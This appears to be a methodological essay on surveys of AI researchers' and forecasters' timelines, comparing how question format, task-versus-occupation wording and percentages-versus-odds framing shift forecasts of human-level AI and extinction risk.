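| Milestone | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Same, 2019 | Years until a 50% chance, 2016 | Same, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good history essay | 25% | 85% | 7 | 10 |
| Fold laundry | 55% | 80% | 5.5 | 10 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 25% | 60% | 8 | 10 |
| Translate as well as an amateur | 50% | 80% | 7 | 5 |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 50% | 90% | 10 | 4 |
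| Write a bestseller | 1% | 20% | 30 | 15 |

For all fifteen milestones included in both surveys, the median probability of reaching the milestone within ten years rose, on average from 40% to 69%. The number of years until a 50% chance fell for nine milestones, rose for five and stayed the same for one. The average dropped from 11.4 to 8.2 years, mostly because of two milestones. On a curve like Vera's, that drop would raise the ten-year probability by about 12 points, but the actual rise was 29 points.

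The history essay is the most striking case. The milestone was harder in the 2019 question than in the 2016 one, because the essay had to suit a college class instead of a high school class, and someone had to have achieved it publicly, whereas in 2016 it was enough that a leading lab could do it. People asked for a year gave a later date, as expected, but the probability rose from 25% to 85% among those asked for one.

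The direction of the format effect changed too. In 2016 the fixed-year questions produced the later 50% date for nine of the fifteen milestones and the earlier one for two. In 2019, when the dates offered were much closer, they produced the later date for four and the earlier one for nine. (The others are ties, or the medians don't determine the order.)

Each of these medians is based on only 10 to 29 answers, and different people answered in the two years, so no single row is very reliable. But the overall pattern is hard to explain unless the dates offered affected the answers, because the passage of time and the new wording applied to both formats, and only one format's medians moved consistently. This suggests that fixed-year questions don't inherently produce later forecasts, and that the 34 years in ESPAI may partly reflect the choice of 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The figure might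 have been lower with 5, 10 and 20 years. Two surveys with fixed-year questions therefore have the same format only if they also offer the same dates.

According to Grace and colleagues, the 40-year horizon in ESPAI's HLMI question began as a mistake, which the team kept so that rounds would stay comparable. The 2017 paper lists 25 years among the 2016 horizons, but this is probably an error, because the 2016 answers reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* are for 20 years.

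Asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will reach 90%, so respondents who doubt it will may invent a date that is too early. This doesn't easily explain the answers for 10% and 50%, though, and the formats already differ by a factor of two at the 10% point for HLMI.

Respondents may also start from their first answer and adjust too little. Both formats begin at the low end, with either the year for a 10% chance or the chance within 10 years. Respondents who adjust upward too little will give years that are too soon in one format and probabilities that are too low in the other, which is the pattern in the HLMI answers. The 2019 milestone answers are evidence against this explanation. Those respondents first gave a one-year probability, typically about 5%, yet their ten-year probabilities were much higher than those of the 2016 respondents, who gave their ten-year probability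 first. A survey could test the explanation properly by asking half of each group the three questions in reverse order.

People may adjust too little for the number of years in a question, giving "within 50 years" a probability not much higher than they would have given "within 10 years". When three dates appear together, respondents take at least some account of the differences, since the HLMI medians rise from 10% to 30% to 50%.

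Forecasts seem to respond less to a date's distance between surveys than within one. For the furthest date offered, the typical median across the fifteen milestones was 90% in 2016, when that date was 50 years away, and 70% in 2019, when it was 10 years away. Someone who gives a milestone a 70% chance within ten years, and thinks the yearly chance stays constant, should give it 99.8% within fifty. This weak response to distance is hard to distinguish from taking the dates as a hint, because in both cases people give too much weight to a date's place in the list and too little to its distance. The distinction matters little when comparing groups.

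Respondents may be reluctant to state high probabilities because writing "90%" commits them to something close to certainty. A fixed-probability question supplies the 90%, so the respondent only has to name a year. This reluctance might contribute to the gap at late dates, as with retail sales in 2073. But more than a quarter of the people asked about 2073 gave a probability of 100%, which a reluctant group wouldn't do. Reluctance also can't explain why people asked for a probability gave HLMI only a 10% chance within ten years, when those asked for a year gave five years for a 10% chance.

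Every median in the 2023 HLMI table is a round number. When people answer in years, they favour 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so someone who thinks 34 years will usually write 20 or 50. This rounding makes the raw medians crude, and the exact doubling from 20 to 40 years is partly luck. But there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour early dates, so it is a poor explanation for a gap that points the same way in every survey. Rounding small chances down to 0% would push fixed-year forecasts later, but only slightly.

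Some respondents may misread the question and give the probability that the milestone arrives *between* the listed dates, instead of the total probability *by* each date. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 80% by year 40 would then write 20%, 30% and 30%, and would look much more sceptical than she is. Respondents can't make this mistake when they are asked to name years.

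Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this misreading while cleaning the 2023 data. They found 196 participants with at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a running total, and removed those answers. Seven of these people, in a survey of 2,778, had also given fixed-year answers that added up to 100%, as if each probability covered a separate period. The true number could be a good deal higher, because the check covered only people who had already given a falling series. It would miss someone whose probabilities for separate periods happened to rise, such as 20%, 30% and 50%. A survey could find out by showing respondents their own curve and asking whether it looks right.

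Of these explanations, the influence of the dates on offer has the strongest evidence, mainly because it is the only one that predicts the reversal in 2019, but it probably isn't the full explanation. The fixed-probability half of ESPAI put the 50% date for HLMI at 20 years. That was the middle of the three dates offered to the other half, who would have given it a probability near 50% if they had simply spread their answers across the scale, but they gave it 30%.

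### Which format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, so they average the two. Their 2017 paper noted that psychologists who study forecasting tend to use fixed-year questions, while recent surveys about HLMI had used fixed-probability questions. Averaging limits the damage if one format is very inaccurate, but it gives no reason to think the truth lies in the middle.

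The obvious way to settle it is to wait for milestones to arrive and compare the scores. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose two groups give an event probabilities *p* and *q*, with *q* the higher, and events of that kind happen with frequency *r*. The difference between their expected Brier scores is

(*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p* − 2*r*).

Lower scores are better, so the group that gave the higher probability does better whenever *r* is greater than the midpoint of *p* and *q*. For HLMI within 20 years, the probability was 50% among people asked for a year and 30% among people asked for a probability. The people who named years therefore score better only if events like this happen more than 40% of the time.

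Milestones also tend to come early or late together, because they all depend on the pace of AI progress, so a hundred milestones might amount to only a few independent tests. If progress is faster than expected, most milestones will come early, and the format that gives earlier dates will look more accurate on nearly all of them. If progress is slower than expected, the ranking will reverse on nearly all of them.

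Scoring only the milestones that have already happened also favors early forecasts, because those milestones are disproportionately the ones that came early. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists two milestones from the 2016 survey that had been reached by the time it was written. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. Both came before the combined 50% dates from 2016, which were mid-2021 for poker and late 2033 for Atari.

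Judging by those two, researchers should have given earlier dates. But across all the milestones, the 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. That is within the range that chance allows (1 to 7), but it is slight evidence that researchers' dates were too early and that the format with the later dates was more accurate.

*Forecasting AI Progress* does not score the formats separately, but its tables of answers make a crude version possible for the two milestones:

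| Forecast | Median from people giving probabilities | Implied by the medians of people naming years | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker within 10 years, asked in 2016 | 70% | Over 90% | Naming years |
| Atari within 10 years, asked in 2016 | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Atari within 5 years, asked in 2019 | 80% | About 60% | Giving probabilities |

The 2019 Atari result contradicts the usual expectation that people who name years are more bullish. That year's fixed-year questions asked about near dates, drew high probabilities, and did better because the milestone arrived within six months. This result follows from the formula, and three forecasts about two events are too few to support any further conclusion.

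The ten-year forecasts from the 2016 survey came due in the middle of 2026, so there is now a better opportunity to check which format produced more accurate forecasts. For the fifteen milestones compared above, people who gave probabilities put the ten-year chance at 40% on average, and the medians of people who named years imply about 55%. The people who named years will probably prove more accurate if clearly more than half of the fifteen had become feasible by then, and less accurate if clearly fewer had. Someone would have to judge whether each milestone had become feasible, which is difficult for those that nobody has formally tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggested in 2022 that language models could probably already do several of the tasks on the list, but reported no known tests.

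To learn about the formats themselves, the scorer would need a measure that shifting all the dates earlier or later cannot improve. One candidate is how well each format ranks the milestones in the order they arrive. If one half of the sample ranked them better, the general pace of AI could not be the reason.

Experiments on other topics offer some guidance, since the answers to their questions can be higher or lower than people expect. *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions on Continuous Variables* (Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1978) found that people were better calibrated when they gave probabilities for stated values than when they gave values for stated probabilities. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas and colleagues, 2008) also found a slight advantage for asking for probabilities.

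This modestly favours fixed-year questions. But when people named values in the 1978 work, the main problem was that their ranges were too narrow, and a range can be too narrow without being centred too early. So even if the finding carries over to AI, it suggests that the 10% and 90% dates may be too close together, but it doesn't show that 34 years is a better estimate than 17.

Adamczewski mentions a more radical view in a footnote. When answers depend this much on the form of the question, perhaps expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", and there is no underlying date for either format to measure. He still prefers to combine the formats, because people need a usable number. The problem also affects comparisons between groups, since a ten-year gap between two groups that answered in different formats is smaller than the gap between AI researchers' own answers in the two formats.

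## Asking about tasks or about occupations

Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" shifts researchers' dates more than asking for probabilities instead of years does. Every ESPAI round has asked some respondents about HLMI, the point when machines can do every task, and others about FAOL, the point when machines could do every occupation. The table shows the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio. The earlier HLMI dates and the 2022 and 2023 FAOL dates come from Grace and colleagues.

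| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2137 | About 76 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

Accounts of the 2016 round give its FAOL date as either 2136 or 2138. The 2022 round's HLMI date was 2059 before the ESPAI team changed its code and data cleaning.

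The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL has nearly halved since 2022, but only because researchers now expect both sooner. The ratio of the FAOL wait to the HLMI wait has risen slightly in every round, so researchers' answers to the two questions are no more consistent than before.

FAOL forecasts are also more erratic. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved about 27 years later while the HLMI date barely changed. Over the next year, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. This last shift is unlikely to be due to chance, since Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who named years and found a p-value of 0.005.

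The size of the gap depends heavily on which probability an analyst picks. In 2023, the 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts applies the ESPAI team's own method at 80% and gets 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL, 733 years apart.

### The raw answers about occupations

Nobody should take 2843 seriously as a forecast, and even 2116 depends a good deal on curve fitting. These are the answers that researchers gave about FAOL in 2023, from Adamczewski's tables:

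| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

At least half of the people who gave probabilities put FAOL at 10% or less by the last date they were offered. Their 50% dates therefore come entirely from the fitted curves, and different curves give very different dates. For someone who gave the median answers, a curve with a constant yearly chance of FAOL that passes through 10% at 50 years reaches 50% after about 330 years. If the yearly chance keeps growing, a Weibull curve through both the 2% and the 10% answers reaches 50% after about 140 years.

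The people who named years gave their 50% dates directly. Their median was 70 years for FAOL and 20 for HLMI, a gap of 50 years in their raw answers. The FAOL dates have also moved closer to the present since 2016, when Grace and colleagues reported medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

Wording has a bigger effect here than format. Among people who named years, asking about occupations multiplied the median wait for a 50% chance by 3.5, while the difference between the two formats for HLMI is a factor of two. The effects also add up, as the median forecasts from the four versions of the question show:

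| Version of the question | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, naming years | 50% | 90% |
| HLMI, giving probabilities | 30% | At least 50% |
| FAOL, naming years | Under 10% | About 23% |
| FAOL, giving probabilities | 2% | 10% |

(The 23% lies on a straight line between the medians for 40 and 70 years. The "at least 50%" reflects a median of 50% within 40 years.)

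Depending on the version of the question, the typical researcher thinks machines either almost certainly will or almost certainly won't match people at everything within 50 years. The first and last rows both come from AI researchers in one survey, and the ESPAI team assigned the versions at random. If the first row had come from computer scientists and the last from economists, most readers would conclude that the two professions disagree deeply about AI.

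### From every task to every occupation

The gap is puzzling because FAOL should apparently come no later than HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then machines can do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. But at 10 and 20 years, the dates included in both fixed-year questions, researchers' median probability is lower for FAOL than for HLMI.

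The survey's designers seem to have thought of the two milestones as nearly the same. AI Impacts headed the FAOL questions "HLMI via jobs" in the 2022 questionnaire. The definition of FAOL even uses "task" to mean an occupation, in a phrase about building machines to "carry out the task".

Still, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable", and the inference fails on some readings of "task". A surgeon reads scans, cuts and stitches, but also decides whether to operate, handles unexpected bleeding, and is responsible for the result. Someone who thinks of a task as a well-defined piece of work might count only the first three. On that reading, machines could do all of a surgeon's tasks without being able to replace the surgeon.

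Machines can also be cheaper than a person at every task in an occupation but more expensive for the occupation as a whole, because passing work between machines adds costs. Suppose an occupation consists of ten tasks, each of which costs $10 when a person does it and $9 when a machine does. If passing the work from one machine to the next costs $2, the nine handovers bring the machines' total to $108, compared with $100 for the person.

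The instruction to ignore aspects for which being human is an advantage may also affect answers to the task and occupation questions differently. Ignoring those aspects usually leaves most of a single task to consider. But they can seem like the whole job of a priest or a nanny, so a respondent may decide, despite the instruction, that no machine will ever do that job.

These readings make it coherent to put FAOL later than HLMI, but they don't easily explain a gap of fifty years or more. Working out how to combine machines that do separate tasks into one that does a whole job is itself a task, as is lowering the cost of the handovers, and machines would by then do both better than people. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that researchers expect machines to do AI research better than people for generations while the world stays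 normal.

Researchers may not have taken "every task" literally. The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. That is three years after the 50% date for HLMI. Both forecasts could be right, because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, who haven't solved those problems. Most HLMI respondents also weren't asked about that task. But the gap suggests that many people answered the HLMI question with more ordinary tasks in mind.

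A similar gap appears within AI research. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, but they expected the occupation of AI researcher to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks. The two answers can both be right, because AI researchers do more than write papers. Still, finding this pattern in a single profession makes it less likely that the gap between HLMI and FAOL comes only from a few unusual jobs at the end of the list.

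### What else differs between the questions

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways besides whether they are about tasks or occupations, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the answers.

The different dates offered in the two questions can't explain much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The last fixed-year date is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, but people who named years saw the same three probabilities in both questions and still gave medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Using the same dates in both questions would resolve the remaining doubt.

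Another difference is that HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while FAOL respondents were not. People who expect a war or a collapse should therefore give later dates for FAOL. But they would have to be remarkably confident of disaster for this to explain the whole gap. The combined forecast for 2051 is 20% for FAOL and more than 50% for HLMI. If the missing assumption were the only reason, researchers would have to put the chance of undisrupted science until then at no more than 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, and believe that a disruption would prevent full automation by that date. An experiment could measure the assumption's effect by adding it to half of the FAOL questions and removing it from half of the HLMI questions.

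The questions that come before FAOL are a more promising explanation. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that as well. When they reached FAOL, they could hardly give an earlier date than the one they had just given for that occupation. In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, HLMI respondents were asked about "every task" at the very beginning, without first being asked to think of an occupation that would be hard to automate. The only example they saw was jury service, and the narrower tasks came several sections later.

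If this is the cause, it isn't obvious which answer is better. Thinking of a hard case may remind people that "every" includes the hardest cases, or it may make them fixate on one job. To measure the effect, a survey could have half of the HLMI respondents first name and forecast one of the last tasks to be automated, and have half of the FAOL respondents skip the individual occupations. If the HLMI and FAOL dates then matched whenever the preparation matched, the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" would not explain the gap.

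AI Impacts says the anonymised 2023 answers are public, so someone could also check how often respondents gave FAOL the same date as the occupation they had named. A close match would show that people treat FAOL as the date of the last job, but not whether they would have given an earlier date if they had not named an occupation.

Respondents may also think of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. The names encourage it, since one milestone is a kind of "intelligence" and the other is about "labor". Grace and colleagues mention this possibility on the basis of their experience with testing the questions, but their own data count against it. They sorted the occupations that respondents expected to be among the last, and these categories came up most often:

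| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

If researchers had put FAOL late because of robotics, plumbers and builders would probably be near the top, but most of these jobs involve little manual work. Respondents also gave machines less time to reach a 50% chance of wiring a new home (17 years) than of proving theorems worthy of a top journal (22 years). Some respondents may still have been thinking of robots. A survey could test this by adding "including physical tasks" to half of the HLMI questions and "excluding physical work" to half of the FAOL questions.

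LEAP asked about occupations with physical work excluded, and its experts gave 2050, much closer to ESPAI's dates for HLMI than to ESPAI's dates for FAOL. This fits the physical-work explanation, but it is weak evidence because LEAP also used less demanding criteria for performance and cost and asked different people.

### Feasibility mistaken for adoption

Respondents may also have answered the FAOL question as if it asked when machines *will* do all the work, even though the FAOL questions open with "Think feasibility, not adoption". In the 2022 questionnaire, FAOL respondents who were asked to name years were also reminded to consider feasibility when they had to name an occupation that would be automated late, whereas HLMI respondents saw the instruction only once.

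But other parts of the wording have the opposite effect. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy. In the same questionnaire, people giving probabilities got no such reminder. They were asked how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen", while the HLMI question asked how likely it was that HLMI "exists". A machine can exist in a laboratory, but if automation has happened, somebody has usually lost a job.

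This misreading could produce a very long gap, because the milestone covers *all* occupations. Most employers might switch to machines within a decade, but if one country required human judges for another seventy years, the milestone would not be reached until that requirement ended. Mowshowitz also considers whether researchers expect people to bar AI from taking over completely.

Professional readers make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review that describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, presents the 69-year gap as a framing effect, meaning that people answered the same question differently when it was asked in a different form. But the review defines HLMI as machines that can do *most* professions as well as a typical person, and FAOL as the actual automation of all professions. Those are different milestones, and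 a long delay between them would be reasonable. The gap looks like a framing effect only under the definitions that respondents saw.

A reviewer's misreading of the question doesn't show that respondents misread it too. But the question was easier for respondents to understand only if they read the instructions carefully, and many people don't. The best test would ask each FAOL respondent for two dates, one for when machines could be built to do every occupation and one for when machines will be doing them. If the first dates were much earlier than the usual FAOL dates, people had probably been including the time needed for adoption in their single answer.

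The existing answers are weak evidence that respondents understood FAOL in more than one way. Adamczewski found that the probabilities implied by the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI answers are not split as strongly. This pattern would appear if respondents read FAOL in two ways, one much more demanding than the other. It would also appear if they read it the same way but disagreed about the date, each being fairly sure of their own. Pooling two question formats that give such different answers may also contribute to the split.

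Comments from the 2022 questionnaire may also be an easier source of evidence. Both sets of questions ended with an optional box for comments on how the respondent had interpreted them. Someone who had not seen the forecasts could sort those comments by whether they mention robots, laws, or machines being put to use, and then compare the forecast dates across the groups. People who leave comments are probably not typical respondents, but their comments would be direct evidence of what they thought they were forecasting.

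None of the experiments needs a survey as large as ESPAI. Based on the spread of the 2023 answers from people who named years, about 50 respondents per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a change that closed half of the gap, measured in ratios of waiting times. Until someone runs the experiments, three causes of the gap remain plausible: the hard case that FAOL respondents have to name, a narrow reading of "task", and confusion with adoption. More than one could easily contribute. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team was still unsure of the cause after the 2024 round.

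### Which date people quote

Anyone reporting when AI researchers expect human-level AI has to choose between two dates more than half a century apart, or give both. To see which people choose, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint on the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave at least one of the dates, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

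Seven articles are a small sample, but all six that gave a single date used the one for HLMI, which would happen only once in 64 times if each choice were a coin toss. Writers could have honest reasons for choosing HLMI. It sounds more like AGI, it comes first in the abstract, and 1,714 people answered that question in 2023, compared with 774 for FAOL. It is still an odd choice for two of the six articles, which are about the economics of transformative AI. The automation of all jobs would seem at least as relevant to that subject as the automation of all tasks.

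AI Impacts has done the same. Its announcement of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and left out FAOL. AI Impacts acknowledged in parentheses in the same sentence that this was biased, since FAOL was conceptually similar and had produced "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the 37-year figure is easier to repeat than the caveat.

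The habit of citing the HLMI date makes AI researchers look more bullish than they do when all their answers are considered. If an analyst compares that date with another group's forecast for the automation of jobs, the other group will seem sceptical even if it agrees with the researchers exactly.

### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski proposes combining the two sets of answers to end the selective quoting. He pools them, resamples the FAOL answers so that both questions count equally, and takes the median across the individual curves. In the merged 2023 forecast, automation "of all tasks or occupations" has a 20% chance of happening by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date alone, and he says he is moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

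His main reason is that most people will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and offering two lets readers pick the one that suits them. The citations support him, since the abstract of the 2023 paper gives both dates and six of the seven articles repeated only the earlier one. He also argues that the ESPAI team is inconsistent, because it keeps HLMI and FAOL separate but averages the answers of people who named years and people who gave probabilities.

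The second argument is less convincing. A year and a probability can describe the same event, even if people translate badly between them, but HLMI and FAOL are the same event only if respondents understood tasks and occupations in a way that makes them so. Nobody has shown that they did. If half of the researchers were thinking of machines that can do any well-defined piece of work, and the other half were thinking of a world in which no job needs a person, then 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

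The equal weights are also hard to justify. They reflect ESPAI's choice to ask the question in two ways, not how many people answered each version or any evidence about which version people understood better. If ESPAI had added a third version, about mental work only, the merged date would move even though no researcher had changed their mind.

Merging makes sense for a reader who needs one range for planning, and a range from 2048 to 2103 is less misleading than "2047" alone. But anyone comparing groups should use the separate dates, which Adamczewski also wants to keep available. A merged date is comparable with one from another survey only if that survey asked both questions and merged the answers with the same weights. Even then, the comparison can still mislead. A group that gave 2073 as its 50% date for both HLMI and FAOL would have the same merged date as the AI researchers, even though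 it expected HLMI much later and FAOL much sooner than they did.

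## Percentages, odds and what the number stands for

In the ESPAI surveys, the choice of question can change the predicted time until roughly the same milestone by a factor of three or four. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked the public about human extinction, the median answer changed by a factor of 750,000.

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside XPT, its 2022 tournament, and asked them for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, then asked them to fill in X so that each risk had a "1-in-X" chance of happening. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The table sets the graduates' medians beside those from the tournament:

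| By 2100 | Superforecasters, in per cent | Experts, in per cent | Graduates, in per cent | Graduates, as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

When the graduates gave percentages, their estimate of the risk was about the same as the experts' and about five times the superforecasters', but when they gave odds, it was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'.

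People don't seem to have worked out either answer beforehand. If the risk stayed constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would give humanity an even chance of lasting about another thousand years. At 1 in 15 million, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, despite the risks from nuclear weapons and asteroids.

The graduates were more consistent about AI's share of the danger. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that a group's ranking of risks can stay the same even when a change of format makes its estimates of their size meaningless.

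### The unit and the examples

The institute changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, so its survey can't show which of them lowered the answers. It also didn't assign the two versions at random. It asked for odds later, from a sample that had already given percentages. That alone is unlikely to have moved the median so far, but a randomized experiment would rule it out.

There are good reasons to suspect that the unit affected the result. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%, and odds in contexts such as lotteries. A 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, while the equal chance of 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Someone who only wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% in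 one format and 1 in a million in the other. The answer box could add to this effect, because the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 and going lower means counting decimal places, whereas anyone can make a "1 in X" chance smaller by typing another zero.

Another reader thought the examples were a more likely cause. Reading about lightning and a newborn becoming president gives people the impression that the survey is about very rare events. The median answer for extinction was close to the figure for the newborn, as you would expect if people had looked for an example that felt similar and adjusted from there.

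The second reader proposed two further versions of the question, which together with the original two would separate the explanations:

| Unit | Examples | Median if only the unit matters | Median if only the examples matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per cent | None | 5% (observed) | 5% (observed) |
| 1 in X | Including 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million | 1 in 15 million (observed) | 1 in 15 million (observed) |
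| Per cent | 50%, 0.0003%, 0.00001% | About 5% | About 1 in 15 million |
| 1 in X | 1 in 2, 1 in 6, 1 in 9, 1 in 14, 1 in 100 | About 1 in 15 million | About 5% |

Both causes could operate at once, and then the two new versions would probably give intermediate results. Everyday examples might also raise answers, so a version with odds and no examples would be useful.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI

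In the tournament itself, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered the same questions in percentages, so a difference in format can't explain why the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

The size of the disagreement depends on how it is measured. The Forecasting Research Institute says that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, the gap is 2.6 points on AI and about 0.5 points on nuclear war, where the experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. But the experts' figure is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. Someone used to thinking in odds would conclude that the experts were seven or eight times as worried about both risks, and that the disagreement on AI was not unusually large.

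It is harder to tell whether either group's estimate would stay the same if the question asked for odds. The reader who suspected that the unit mattered asked whether high expert estimates of AI risk might result from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or range a question brings to mind. People often cite the typical expert's estimate of a few per cent as a reason to take AI risk seriously. The reader suggested that if the tournament had asked for odds, they might now be citing 1 in 50,000.

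The tournament also gave its forecasters more direct anchors. Its background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that many others saw the well-known estimate of 10% as the most pessimistic respectable opinion and didn't want to go above it. However, the superforecasters could read the same material, and their median was 13 times lower than 5%. The experts may have ended up near the listed figures because they had been reading the same arguments for years.

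An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that they expected it to be smaller among tournament participants. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the question would influence them less, and superforecasters should be better than educated members of the public at converting between percentages and odds.

The sceptical reader agreed but pointed out that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. Both groups would be far less susceptible to the format than the graduates, but the experts' answer would now be slightly lower than the superforecasters'.

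Those factors are invented, and the employee's reply is also a conjecture. The institute had tried the odds version only on the graduates. The tournament offers one piece of indirect evidence. Its superforecasters also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, and their median was 0.0001%, or one in a million. They were evidently willing to write very small percentages, so their 0.38% for 2100 is less likely to have been a vague way of saying "almost impossible". Their estimate for 2100 might still have been lower if they had been asked for odds.

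The gap may also have causes other than units. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction from AI. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. This suggests that the disagreement was not just the result of careless numerical errors. But both groups used percentages throughout, so neither had a chance to learn whether its answers depended on that format.

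### Research on very small probabilities

Waiting for outcomes won't settle which unit is better. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes extinction as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback", and even in 2100 the usual scoring rule, the Brier score, would barely separate the groups. If AI has not caused human extinction by then, the experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001. The rule is practically useless for smaller probabilities, because a forecaster who says 0.001% when the right answer is 0.000001% loses only about one ten-billionth of a point.

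For its long-range questions, XPT instead rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that no one can check for decades, but it can't detect an error that everyone shares. If asking for percentages makes everyone's answers a hundred times too high, the best prediction of those answers will be too high by the same factor.

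Shorter-range questions can show which group forecasts better in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This weakens the case for using the superforecasters' record as a reason to prefer their extinction figure, but it doesn't show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate.

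The institute planned to study the problem directly. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat a very small probability as zero but tend to give it too much weight when a researcher asks them to think about the event. A survey about extinction makes people think about extinction, so this overweighting could raise the estimates of every group surveyed.

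The plan was to test whether skilled forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another when the forecasters have strong incentives. It would also test whether those judgments are accurate in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true answer. For example, the researchers could build a simulation in which a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, let forecasters study how it works, and ask half of them for a percentage and half for odds. If the percentage group said 1% and the odds group said 1 in 20,000, the odds group would be much closer to the truth. The result might not carry over to AI, where nobody understands the rules as well, but it would be better evidence than any now available from forecasts of extinction.

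Morris also mentions asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Comparing two risks may be easier than producing a number. But a familiar risk is also an example, and the examples may be what lowered the graduates' answers. To find out whether this method has the same problem, researchers would need to vary the comparison and see whether people give a higher estimate of extinction after a comparison with car accidents than after one with lightning.

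In response to the plan, Stan Pinsent proposed letting people first choose an order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also thought that people who mean 0.000001% are much more likely to write 0.001% than the other way round, because they seldom think about probabilities that small. If so, the errors don't cancel out when researchers take a median.

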